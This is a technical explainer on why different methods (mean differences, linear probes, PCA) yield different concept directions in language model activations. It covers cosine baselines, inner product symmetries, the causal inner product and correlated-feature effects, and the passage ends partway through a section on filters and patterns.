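# Why different methods find different directions for the same concept in a language model

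## What a concept direction is and how two are compared

A large language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each of its layers, it computes a list of numbers, or vector, for each token. This vector is the token's activation at that layer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model used repeatedly in experiments on this subject, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers each.

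A concept direction is a vector in this space that researchers take to stand for a concept or trait, such as truthfulness, deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Its orientation matters, but its length does not. With a good direction, an operator can watch for the trait by measuring how far activations extend along the direction, and can strengthen or weaken the trait by pushing activations along it. Researchers have several methods for finding such directions, and they usually compare two directions by the cosine of the angle between them. Published cosines between directions for nominally the same concept range from about 0.8 to about −0.5, and researchers have not agreed on how to interpret the low ones.

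### The linear representation hypothesis

Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, pass an activation vector called the residual stream from layer to layer. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds it back. At the end, the model scores every token i in its vocabulary by a dot product, uᵢ · h, where h is the final state of the stream and uᵢ is a fixed vector for that token. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, stresses that this last step depends on the stream only through its projection onto the vocabulary vectors. Directions therefore matter at the output by construction. Under the linear representation hypothesis, the model also represents concepts as directions.

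Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) formalized the hypothesis in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) breaks their formalization down into three statements. In the subspace form, a concept such as grammatical gender has one shared subspace, in the simplest case a single line, that contains the differences between the members of all pairs like "king" and "queen". In the measurement form, the concept can be read by a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. In the intervention form, adding a suitable vector to the activations, called a steering vector, changes the concept in the model's output. Park and colleagues proved that one particular inner product, the rule that defines lengths and angles, unifies the three forms.

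Lee and colleagues caution in their survey that the proofs cover only the last layer, whereas experimenters mostly find the clearest directions in the middle of the network. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. The hypothesis also fails for some concepts. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linear representation is well defined only for a stated model, layer, concept definition and dataset. Comparing two vectors that differ in any of these may therefore mean comparing answers to different questions.

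### Three ways to extract a direction

The simplest method is the mean difference:

v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the average activation on examples with the concept and μ⁻ the average on examples without it. Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 for character traits, are mean differences over contrasting prompts. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) describes a typical procedure. The researchers write eight instructions that ask for the trait and eight that ask for its opposite, and pair each with 15 questions. A second model scores the answers, and the researchers keep only coherent ones that match the instruction, about 200 for the trait and 200 for its opposite. They average the activations for each set and subtract the opposite's average from the trait's.

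The procedure works only if the model produces both kinds of answer. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) applied it to 53 traits, but gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, refused to write "evil" answers, so there was no positive average to subtract from. Pairing prompts carefully can sharpen the contrast. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) put the same unfinished factual sentence after two system prompts, one describing an honest assistant and the other a deceptive one, so that the wording of the sentence cancels in the subtraction.

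A linear probe starts from the task of telling the two classes apart. Logistic regression models the probability that an activation h carries the concept as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

and chooses the weights w and offset b that make the known labels most likely, usually with a penalty that keeps w small. The direction is w. Linear discriminant analysis reaches a similar goal by a closed formula, w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻), where Σ is the covariance of the activations within the classes. The factor Σ⁻¹ is all that separates it from the mean difference. It turns down the directions in which activations vary a great deal and turns up the quiet ones, so the two methods handle correlated features differently.

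Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a mean difference is a displacement from one point in activation space to another, while probe weights are a rule for turning activations into scores. Software stores both as arrays of the same size, so it is easy to compute a cosine between them, but whether that cosine is meaningful depends on the inner product.

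The remaining common method is principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for the direction of greatest variation. In the version that *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes, researchers take the activation difference dᵢ for each contrasting pair, subtract the average difference d̄, and find the unit vector u that maximises

Σᵢ (u · (dᵢ − d̄))²

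The direction PCA finds has no natural sign, so labelled examples are used to decide which end means "more of the concept". If every pair is subtracted in the same order, concept minus no concept, then centring removes d̄, which is exactly the vector the mean-difference method would have reported. PCA then finds the direction along which the remaining differences vary most.

The mean difference and the first principal component are still sometimes similar. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) ran PCA on the average activations of models playing hundreds of different characters. The first component separated assistant-like roles such as "consultant" from fantastical ones such as "ghost". Its cosine with a mean difference (the default assistant minus the average character) was above 0.71 at the middle layer of all three models. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors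 in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) compared a mean difference with a first principal component for five traits, including formality and sentiment, in two smaller models, and got cosines between −0.54 and +0.32. The results may differ because the characters varied mainly in their distance from the assistant, whereas formality need not be the main way in which activations vary. Lu and colleagues recommend the mean difference for use in other models.

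### Cosine similarity and what counts as low

The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Its square is the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other, so that share is 64% for a cosine of 0.8 and 4% for a cosine of 0.2.

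Judging a cosine of 0.2 requires knowing what cosines unrelated vectors typically have. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) gives the standard derivation. Take a random vector of length 1 in d dimensions. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, and all the coordinates have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. The vector's cosine with any fixed direction behaves like one of these coordinates, so it averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√d. In 4,096 dimensions that is 1/64, or about 0.016. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) counts a cosine as above chance when it exceeds twice this standard deviation, or about 0.03 here. A cosine of 0.2 is well above that threshold, at almost 13 standard deviations from zero.

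The calculation assumes that the vectors are equally free to point anywhere in the 4,096 dimensions, and activations are not like that. They vary a lot along a few axes and very little along most. The participation ratio expresses this as a single number:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal axis. It equals the full width if the variance is even, and 1 if all of it lies on one line. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, measured it in small transformers with activations of 768 numbers and found values of roughly ten in the middle layers and seventy or more at the last. Width is a poor guide to such figures. Across eighteen models, Guda found that the part of the stream most closely tied to the next-token prediction had fewer than 20 effective dimensions on prompts with one-word answers, however wide the model was, although the remaining variation was spread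 thinly over thousands more.

The participation ratio also determines how large a cosine to expect by chance. Suppose two independent vectors have the same spread as the activations, centred on zero. Their squared dot product averages Σλᵢ² and their squared lengths each average Σλᵢ, so their cosine has a typical size of about 1/√PR. With 100 effective dimensions that is 0.1. A cosine of 0.2 is then two standard deviations from zero, and about one random pair in twenty would be at least that far from zero. That makes it unremarkable, although it would be overwhelming evidence of a relationship if random vectors were spread evenly over all the dimensions of the activation space.

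Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, measured how much the choice of random vectors matters for one steering vector, a mean difference against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B. Random vectors from the whole space had cosines with it of typical size 0.014, as the formula predicts. Confining the random vectors to the eight principal axes of greatest variation raised the typical size to 0.34. They also rebuilt the steering vector from its own contrasting pairs after flipping the order of each pair at random, which should remove the link with the concept. The typical size rose to 0.58, and a quarter of these scrambled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the original, because the pair differences shared so much of their direction that flipping signs could not remove it. A reported cosine is therefore of little use unless the researcher says which kind of random vector it was compared with.

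Raw activations can share a large common offset, which gives even random pairs a high cosine. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* reports an average cosine of 0.75 between random pairs of text activations at the middle layers of UniAR, a model that generates both text and images. A mean difference subtracts the offset, so 0.75 is not the chance level for directions computed that way, but comparisons of raw activations would be badly misleading if the offset were left in.

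Noise also limits how high the cosine between two methods can be, because even a single method can find different directions in different samples of the data. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) tests this by splitting the topics in the data into halves, in twenty different ways, and fitting a direction on each half. For English text in one model, agreement between halves was 0.79 for mean differences and 0.33 for the weights of a logistic regression probe. For Yoruba, the figures were 0.21 and 0.12. The comparison somewhat favours mean differences, since it uses the layers where those agreed best. If the noise in the two halves is independent, two methods that estimate the same direction in the English data, each fitted on a separate half, should reach a cosine of only about √(0.79 × 0.33), or 0.51.

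So there is no universal threshold for a "low" cosine. A cosine can be low in two different senses: close to what suitably chosen random vectors give, or well below what the methods' own reliability would allow. Published values show no consistent pattern even when the method stays the same and only the examples change. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) elicited the same traits through descriptions, dialogues and narration, and found cosines below 0.5 between the resulting persona vectors. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), two mean differences for one behaviour, built from different kinds of examples, had a cosine of 0.80 in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, 0.26 in the 4-billion-parameter version and −0.01 in a Qwen model.

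### Identifiability and the inference from agreement

Suppose a café bill shows one coffee and one cake for £7. The coffee might cost £3 and the cake £4, or the other way round. With a second bill, for two coffees and one cake at £10, we can work out that the coffee costs £3 and the cake £4. But if every customer orders one of each, no number of bills will be enough to work out the prices. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when only one value fits the available evidence. Venkatesh and Kurapath apply the term to steering vectors, calling one identifiable if no other vector, apart from rescaled copies, would produce the same outputs across all prompts and steering strengths.

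The same problem arises with probes. Bajwa and Poesio measured theirs by AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. On held-out deception examples of the same kind as the training data, a mean difference probe and a logistic regression probe both scored 1.000. A direction that perfectly separates a finite set of examples still does so when tilted slightly, so a perfect score never identifies a unique direction. When there are fewer training activations than dimensions, the direction is even less determined, because one can add to the probe's weights any vector at right angles to all of those activations without changing any training score.

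In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed testing a personality trait by measuring it in different ways and checking that the results agree. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) applies their method to two software tools that score people's traits from online posts. The tools' scores for the same trait had an average correlation of 0.06, which alone would suggest that they captured different traits. But the tools largely agreed on which traits were stronger than others, for instance whether a post was more neurotic than extraverted. The researchers concluded that both tools captured the same traits on different scales.

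Research on language models uses the same reasoning with cosines in place of correlations. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) cites a cosine of 0.90 between directions from separately fine-tuned models, against a measured chance level of 0.11, as part of the evidence that a harmful persona is one object inside the model. The formula 1/√d would give a chance level of 0.014. Bajwa and Poesio take cosines well below 1 between their probes as a sign that the directions are different, which is correct as geometry. The inference at issue here goes further and treats a trait as real if independent methods find the same direction, and as not real if they don't.

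Agreement between methods is good evidence that a model has a trait only if the methods are independent. Methods that learn from the same contrasting examples can all pick up the same accidental feature of those examples. Concluding from disagreement that the model lacks the trait requires more. The evidence must identify a single direction, and every method must aim at that direction rather than at another vector that serves the method's purpose equally well. If either condition fails, two methods can return nearly perpendicular vectors for a trait that the model really has.

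## Why cosine depends on the choice of inner product

Computing a cosine requires choosing an inner product. Researchers nearly always use the ordinary dot product, which treats the numbers in an activation as distances along perpendicular axes of equal scale. At the output of a language model, the predictions provide no basis for preferring the dot product. Two directions there can have a cosine of 0.995 in one version of a model and 0.10 in another version that makes identical predictions. Earlier in the network, there is usually much less freedom to change cosines without changing the predictions, though the amount varies from place to place.

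### The softmax symmetry

A language model turns its token scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ · h) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ · h)

As before, h is the final activation and uᵢ is the vector for token i. Take any invertible matrix A. Multiply every token vector by A, and every final activation by A⁻ᵀ, the transpose of the inverse of A. The scores stay the same:

(Auᵢ) · (A⁻ᵀh) = uᵢᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀh = uᵢ · h

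So every probability stays the same too, in every context. Adding one constant vector to all the token vectors also leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it shifts all the scores in a context equally. Park and colleagues point out that the training objective depends on the vectors only through these probabilities, so it has the same value for every version.

The dot product of two token vectors changes from u₁ᵀu₂ to u₁ᵀAᵀAu₂. These are equal for every pair only if AᵀA is the identity matrix, which means A is a rotation or a reflection.

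For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) have a cosine of 1/√1.01, or 0.995. If A stretches the second coordinate a hundredfold, the vectors become (1, 0) and (1, 10), and their cosine falls to 1/√101, or 0.10. To compensate, the second coordinate of every final activation shrinks a hundredfold, so (2, 3) becomes (2, 0.03). That activation's score against the second vector is 2.3 both before the change (2 + 3 × 0.1) and after it (2 + 0.03 × 10). Every other score is also unchanged, so no experiment on the model's outputs could distinguish the two versions.

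An invertible matrix can give any two non-parallel vectors any cosine strictly between −1 and 1, but parallel vectors stay parallel. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) proved a converse in *All or None*. If two models give the same next-token probabilities, and their vectors span the whole space, then an invertible linear map connects their vectors. Under suitable conditions, a property such as "the difference between 'easy' and 'easiest' is parallel to the difference between 'lucky' and 'luckiest'" therefore holds in all such models or in none. The angle between non-parallel vectors can differ from one such model to another.

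### The causal inner product

Since the predictions do not determine an inner product, Park and colleagues looked for one that reflects meaning. They define a concept as a factor of variation that can change on its own, as gender does between "king" and "queen". Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable, because no word can be in French and Russian at once.

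They take as a premise that causally separable concepts should have orthogonal directions, and they call any inner product that makes them orthogonal a causal inner product. Veitch (2023), in *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, a short talk on the work, described this orthogonality as a desideratum that the researchers put in, and said that the ordinary dot product generally doesn't satisfy it.

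This premise connects probes with steering vectors. Let γ be the direction that differences between token vectors share for a concept, such as "queen" minus "king" for gender. It works as a probe, because the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are

log P(queen) / P(king) = (u_queen − u_king) · h

and the right-hand side is proportional to γ · h. Let λ be a steering vector for gender that works perfectly. Adding it to h raises the odds of "queen" against "king" but leaves every causally separable concept alone. For that, λ needs a positive dot product with the token direction for gender and a dot product of zero with the token direction of every separable concept.

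Now write the causal inner product of a and b as aᵀMb, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length. The vector Mγ meets both conditions. Its dot product with γ is γᵀMγ, a squared length, which is positive. Its dot product with the token direction of any separable concept is zero, because that is what the premise demands. If there are enough separable concepts to span the space, only one direction meets the conditions, so up to its length

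λ = Mγ

Multiplying by M therefore converts the probe into the steering vector. Their ordinary cosine similarity can still be low, even though both belong to the same concept.

It remains to find M. Checking every pair of concepts is hopeless, so Park and colleagues turned to the vocabulary. They assume that for a token drawn at random from it, causally separable concepts are statistically independent. For example, learning that a random word is French says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This narrows M down without fixing it. In 4,096 dimensions a symmetric matrix has 8,390,656 free entries, and making 4,096 directions mutually orthogonal uses up 8,386,560 of them. The other 4,096 remain open. The researchers write that they have no principle for choosing these, and they take the simplest option:

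M = Cov(u)⁻¹

This is the inverse covariance matrix of the token vectors. Using it is equivalent to rescaling the token vectors so that they vary equally in all directions (whitening) and then taking ordinary dot products.

One clear merit of this choice is that the softmax symmetry does not change the causal cosine. When A multiplies the token vectors, their covariance becomes A Cov(u) Aᵀ, and the inverse of that matrix cancels the factors of A in the two vectors being compared. Recomputing the covariance after the hundredfold stretch would therefore give the same causal cosine as before. The value still depends on the vocabulary and on the 4,096 numbers that the researchers set by convention.

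### The LLaMA-2 experiment and the whitening objection

Park and colleagues tested the idea on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, with 27 concepts. Most were grammatical, such as the change from a verb to its past tense, and others included gender, capitalisation and pairs of languages. They estimated each concept's direction by averaging the differences between the two words in each of 4 to 63 pairs. Then they left out one pair at a time and measured how far its difference extended along the average of the others. For every concept except the relation between a thing and one of its parts, these differences extended much further along the direction than the differences between random pairs of words did.

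Under the causal inner product, most concepts were nearly orthogonal to each other, with clusters among the verb forms and among the languages. The French-to-Spanish direction separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, but the gender direction did not. To steer the model, the researchers multiplied the gender direction by M and added the result to the final activation for prompts such as "Long live the". "Queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word, while the odds of "King" against "king" hardly changed.

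The ordinary dot product did better than expected. In LLaMA-2, like the causal inner product, it made most separable concepts nearly orthogonal, although the direction from frequent to infrequent words overlapped with many concepts it should have been orthogonal to. In Gemma-2B, the dot product captured no semantic structure, but the causal inner product still did. One suggested reason is that Gemma uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score output tokens, which would give the origin a meaning.

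Critics object that the near-orthogonality may have nothing to do with concepts. As Yao and colleagues summarise the point, vectors in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway, and whitening can make them so. A short calculation shows how serious this is. Whiten k token vectors in d dimensions, and suppose that they come out about equally long. The mean squared cosine between two different tokens is then about

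(1 − d/k) / d

whatever the vectors were to begin with. For LLaMA-2, with 32,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine is 0.015. An untrained model with random token vectors would have the same figure, so near-orthogonality after whitening is no evidence that the model has learned which concepts are separable.

The clusters are also weaker evidence than they look. If vectors a, b and c are orthogonal and equally long, b − a and c − a have a cosine of 0.5 only because they share a. The word lists overlap in this way, with "accept" to "accepts" under one concept and "accept" to "accepted" under another.

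Whitening does not explain every result, however. In a model with random vectors, the difference between "king" and "queen" would be nearly orthogonal to the difference between "actor" and "actress", since the pairs have no word in common. The leave-one-out test found that such differences point in similar directions in LLaMA-2, so the shared directions are real. The Wikipedia test is also valid evidence, because it uses activations from actual text. The steering test adds less evidence than it seems to, because its result is determined by inner products the researchers had already computed. At the last layer, adding αλ changes the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by exactly αλ · (u_queen − u_king), which is α times the causal inner product of the gender direction with that pair of words.

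Yao and colleagues conclude that stating the inner product openly has at least turned a vague disagreement into a precise one about which inner product supports the claim of orthogonality. When comparing two methods after whitening, a high cosine between two token directions is strong evidence that they are related, because chance would give about 0.015. A cosine near zero is much less informative, because almost any two vectors would have one.

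### Displacements and probes

The difference between γ and λ is one case of the general difference between displacements, such as mean differences, and probes. Yao and colleagues work out how each transforms when the coordinates change. If every activation h becomes Bh, a displacement v becomes Bv, but probe weights w must become B⁻ᵀw for the probe to give each activation the same score as before.

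Units of measurement behave the same way. Switching from kilometres to metres multiplies a distance by 1,000 but divides a price per kilometre by 1,000. Asking how similar a distance is to a price per kilometre would make little sense.

Suppose (1, 0.1) is both the steering vector and the probe for some concept, so their cosine is 1. If we shrink the second coordinate of the activations a hundredfold, as in the earlier example, the steering vector becomes (1, 0.001) and the probe becomes (1, 10). Their cosine is now 0.10, although the steering vector has the same effect and the probe gives the same output as before.

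The dot product of the two vectors is 1.01 both before and after the change of coordinates, because B and B⁻ᵀ cancel, so the cosine changes only because the vectors' lengths do. A change of coordinates can therefore move a positive cosine between a displacement and a probe anywhere between 0 and 1, but it cannot make the cosine negative. This means the choice of coordinates cannot explain a clearly negative cosine between a probe and a mean difference for the same trait.

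Yao and colleagues prove that no rule for turning probes into displacements gives consistent results under every invertible change of coordinates, except the rule that sends every probe to zero. An inner product gives a rule that is consistent only under rotations and reflections, and under uniform rescaling if length does not matter. So the cosine between a probe and a steering vector can be meaningful once someone has chosen an inner product and can justify it. Adding probe weights to activations as a steering vector requires a stronger assumption, because the length of the vector then matters too.

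Some methods also need an inner product to find a direction, though taking a difference of means does not. PCA needs one because the direction of greatest variation depends on how one measures length. Probes with the usual penalty on large weights need one for the same reason. Rescaling the activations and refitting such a probe produces a different classifier rather than the old one in new coordinates.

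A low cosine between a probe's weights and a mean difference can come almost entirely from their being different kinds of object. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared vectors for 150 probes, covering 25 tasks and three layers in each of two models. Multiplying a probe's weights by the covariance of the activations gives its activation pattern, which changes by B when h becomes Bh, as a displacement does. The median cosine between weights and pattern was 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B, while the median between pattern and mean difference was 0.99 in both models. Noise in the fitting explains little of this gap, since even the two least similar of five fits of the same probe had a median cosine above 0.8.

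Three of the researchers behind the causal inner product have since concluded that no single inner product is enough. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, describe adding probe weights to an activation as a "type mismatch". They propose dual steering instead. It starts from the average token vector that the model predicts,

φ(h) = Σᵢ P(i) uᵢ

adds a multiple of the probe weights to that average, and then looks for the activation that would produce the new average. They prove that when an activation with a given probe score changes the predicted distribution as little as possible, dual steering reaches it.

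For a small step, dual steering amounts to multiplying the probe weights by the inverse covariance of the token vectors, with each token weighted by its current probability. The causal inner product has the same form but weights all tokens equally. The right conversion of the probe weights therefore varies with the context. In one test on Gemma-3-4B, the researchers steered the next verb in an unfinished sentence towards the third person. Adding the probe weights directly also moved probability to the unrelated word "to". Dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates".

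### Which symmetries the rest of the network has

The softmax argument applies only to the last layer. In the middle of the network, where most concept directions come from, each component reads the residual stream through a normalisation layer. The common kind, RMSNorm, divides an activation by the root mean square of its coordinates, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain.

The division in RMSNorm rules out most changes of coordinates. Suppose we multiply the second coordinate of the stream by 100 and try to compensate in the weights that read from the stream. The activation (1, 0) keeps its length, while (0, 1) becomes 100 times longer. RMSNorm divides each by its own length, so the compensation would have to differ between activations, which fixed weights cannot do. Rotations and reflections avoid this problem because they preserve length. *Stealing Part of a Production Language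 Model* (2024) notes in its appendix that arguments that allow any invertible matrix in a network without normalisation work only for rotations and reflections once normalisation is present.

*SliceGPT* (2024), a method for compressing language models, relies on this remaining freedom. Rotating the whole stream changes no output, provided that the weights undo the rotation wherever a component reads from the stream. *ARO* (2026) stresses that the same rotation must apply to every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream, in all layers at once. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) adds uniform rescaling to the allowed changes, since RMSNorm removes it.

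*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that the RMSNorm gains limit which rotations and reflections leave the model's output unchanged. If no two coordinates share the same gains in every layer, the only ones that do are those that reorder the coordinates and flip some of their signs. Folding the gains into the neighbouring weights removes this restriction.

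LayerNorm, an older kind of normalisation, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1). It allows only reordering the coordinates and flipping all their signs together, although *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how engineers can rewrite such a network with RMSNorm. Sweeney tested the theory on seven models. Permitted changes altered the outputs by at most 0.00013, which is rounding error, while flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, altered them by 105.8.

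All of these changes preserve cosine, because (Qa) · (Qb) = a · b for any rotation or reflection Q. Since Q⁻ᵀ = Q, displacements and probe weights change in the same way, so the cosine between a probe and a steering vector is also preserved. The hundredfold stretch is therefore not an allowed change in the residual stream, and the softmax symmetry cannot explain a low cosine there.

The stretch becomes possible after the final normalisation layer. We can divide the gain on one coordinate by 100 and multiply that coordinate by 100 in every output token vector. The predictions stay exactly the same, as long as the model does not also use those vectors to read tokens in. This method can rescale each coordinate separately, but it cannot apply every invertible matrix. The softmax argument allows every invertible matrix only if we ignore how the network computes h, as Marconato and colleagues do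 by treating the functions from text to vectors as unconstrained.

There is again a lot of freedom inside the attention mechanism. How much one token draws on another depends on the dot product q · k of a query vector q and a key vector k. Yao and colleagues observe that multiplying all the queries in an attention head by any invertible matrix Λ and all the keys by Λ⁻ᵀ leaves these products unchanged. Many models also rotate pairs of coordinates in queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. In those models, Λ can only rotate and rescale each pair separately, but this can still change cosines.

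This matters for KeyDiff, which saves memory by using the cosines between keys to decide which ones to discard. Yao and colleagues point out that KeyDiff could discard different tokens under two sets of weights that compute the same function. They dispute that cosines between keys can explain why the method performs well, but they do not dispute that it does.

### Whether a definite value is a meaningful one

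Many inner products keep their values when the residual stream is rotated, and each defines its own cosine. The ordinary dot product a · b is one. Others are aᵀΣb and aᵀΣ⁻¹b, where Σ is the covariance of the activations, because Σ rotates with the stream. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), for example, compares probes by the covariance-weighted cosine, which uses Σ. The network's symmetries therefore don't determine which cosine to use.

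The ordinary dot product can also be unreliable in the residual stream, where a few coordinates have very large values. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compared the safety directions of base models with those of their successors. In one case, the ordinary cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which part of the data the researchers used, because those few coordinates dominated it. They did not interpret these figures. For their main results, they first divided each coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model, which amounts to choosing a different inner product. That choice depends on the axes, so rotating the whole network without changing its outputs would generally change the rescaled cosine.

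One argument for the ordinary dot product comes from training. The softmax symmetry means that many versions of a model fit the data equally well, but gradient descent, the standard training procedure, may still be more likely to produce some of them. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) studies a simplified model of language in which each token corresponds to a combination of yes-or-no concepts. It isolates part of the prediction problem and assumes that the vectors start out orthogonal and equally long. Under gradient descent, the token difference and the activation difference for the same concept then end up pointing the same way, so λ and γ coincide without any conversion.

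In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between the two kinds of difference was between 0.97 and 0.99. The researchers then tested for the same effect in LLaMA-2 with French sentences and their Spanish translations. The activation difference had a higher cosine with the French-to-Spanish token direction than with unrelated ones, but the cosines were well below those in the simulations. The researchers attribute the lower values partly to the complexity of real language, and add that abstract concepts may not lie along a single line.

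Jiang and colleagues also give a reason why unrelated concepts would be nearly orthogonal under the ordinary dot product. But in their simulations, even concepts that depended on each other were nearly orthogonal, so a cosine near zero does not show that two concepts are independent. Their work explains why the ordinary dot product did reasonably well in LLaMA-2, but it does not justify relying on the dot product in every model, and Gemma-2B is a counterexample. The work also does not address the middle layers.

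A more direct defence of cosine is that a trained model has one set of weights, and an engineer monitoring a deployed model for deception has no use for other versions. Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of those weights is a fact about that model. But they argue that if a property varies between sets of weights that compute the same function, it belongs to those particular weights and the training run that produced them. Anyone making a broader claim should show that the property is stable across random seeds and training runs, which researchers rarely do.

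This reply is strongest for queries, keys and the final layer. The known exact symmetries of the residual stream preserve cosine, but that does not quite make cosine a property of the function the model computes. Sweeney's theorem covers changes of coordinates within one architecture, and two networks could in principle behave identically without such a change relating their residual streams. The cosine between two directions in the residual stream is still a legitimate measurement for an engineer working with one model. However, it may not reflect the model's behaviour, because two vectors can differ by a component that later layers map to zero, which lowers the cosine without changing what the model does.

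## How fitting methods and correlated features change the direction

A mean difference and a trained probe can give nearly perpendicular vectors for the same concept, even with the same activations, labels and inner product. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that the mean difference depends only on the two class averages, while a probe uses every training activation. If the activations' coordinates are correlated within each class, the two methods give different vectors, and both can be correct.

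### The mean difference and the best discriminant

For example, suppose each activation has two numbers, and the concept raises the average of the first by 1 without changing the average of the second. The mean difference, δ, is then (1, 0).

Within each class, let the first number have variance 1 and the second variance 0.04, with a covariance of 0.18 between them. Their correlation is 0.18 / (1 × 0.2), or 0.9. With Σ for this covariance matrix, the linear discriminant is

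w = Σ⁻¹δ = (0.04, −0.18) / 0.0076

Only the orientation matters, so we can drop the division. The cosine between w and δ is 0.04 / √(0.04² + 0.18²), or 0.22.

The discriminant gives the second number 4.5 times as much weight as the first, although the second has the same average in both classes, because the second helps estimate the noise in the first. When the first is unusually high for its class, the second usually is too, and the best estimate of the noise in the first is 0.18 / 0.04 = 4.5 times the second's deviation from its average. Subtracting that estimate cuts the noise variance from 1 to 0.19 and leaves the gap between the class averages at 1. With normally distributed noise, AUROC rises from 0.76 for the mean difference to 0.95 for the discriminant, and no other direction does better.

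The cosine between the mean difference δ and the discriminant Σ⁻¹δ is always positive, because δᵀΣ⁻¹δ is positive for any invertible covariance matrix Σ. It equals 1 only if δ lies along a principal axis of the noise. If the variance along the noisiest axis is κ times the variance along the quietest, the cosine can be as low as 2√κ / (1 + κ), which is about 0.02 when κ is 10,000. A low positive cosine is therefore unsurprising, but a clearly negative one needs another explanation, such as an error in estimating Σ or the two directions being computed from different data.

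Most trained probes lie somewhere between the two extremes, because of the penalty that keeps their weights small. For the discriminant, one can get a similar effect by adding a constant r to every variance before inverting. In the example this gives

(Σ + rI)⁻¹δ ∝ (0.04 + r, −0.18)

where I is the identity matrix. The cosine with δ rises from 0.22 at r = 0 to 0.71 at r = 0.14, and to 0.95 when r equals the average of the two variances, 0.52. Logistic regression behaves in much the same way. Under a very heavy penalty the weights stay close to zero, so the probe gives every example a probability near one half. The training procedure then pushes the weights along the difference between the class averages, if the classes are equally large.

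This helps explain why some researchers find almost no difference between the methods. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared logistic regression with the mean difference at each layer of a Llama and a Qwen model. For compassion, the average cosine was 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, where the honest and dishonest examples overlapped more. The researchers suggest that when the classes overlap, the probe's direction has to differ from the mean difference to classify more examples correctly. A strong penalty or noise that has little correlation with the concept could also produce cosines near 1, so the high figures do not show that the two methods agree in general.

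### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists met this problem before language model researchers did. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned against reading a classifier's weights as a map of where the brain processes something. In their simplest example, one sensor records a brain signal plus a heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best weights for recovering the signal are (1, −1), because subtracting the second sensor from the first removes the heartbeat. Someone who took a large weight as evidence of the signal would wrongly conclude that the second sensor recorded it too.

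Haufe and colleagues distinguish between a filter and a pattern. A filter is a set of weights that extracts a signal from the data, as a probe does. A pattern describes how strongly the signal appears in each measurement. It belongs to what they call a forward model, which explains how the signal produces the data:

x = as + ε

Here x is the measured data, s the signal, a its pattern and ε the noise. If the signal is the class label, coded so that the two classes are one unit apart, a is the difference between the class means.

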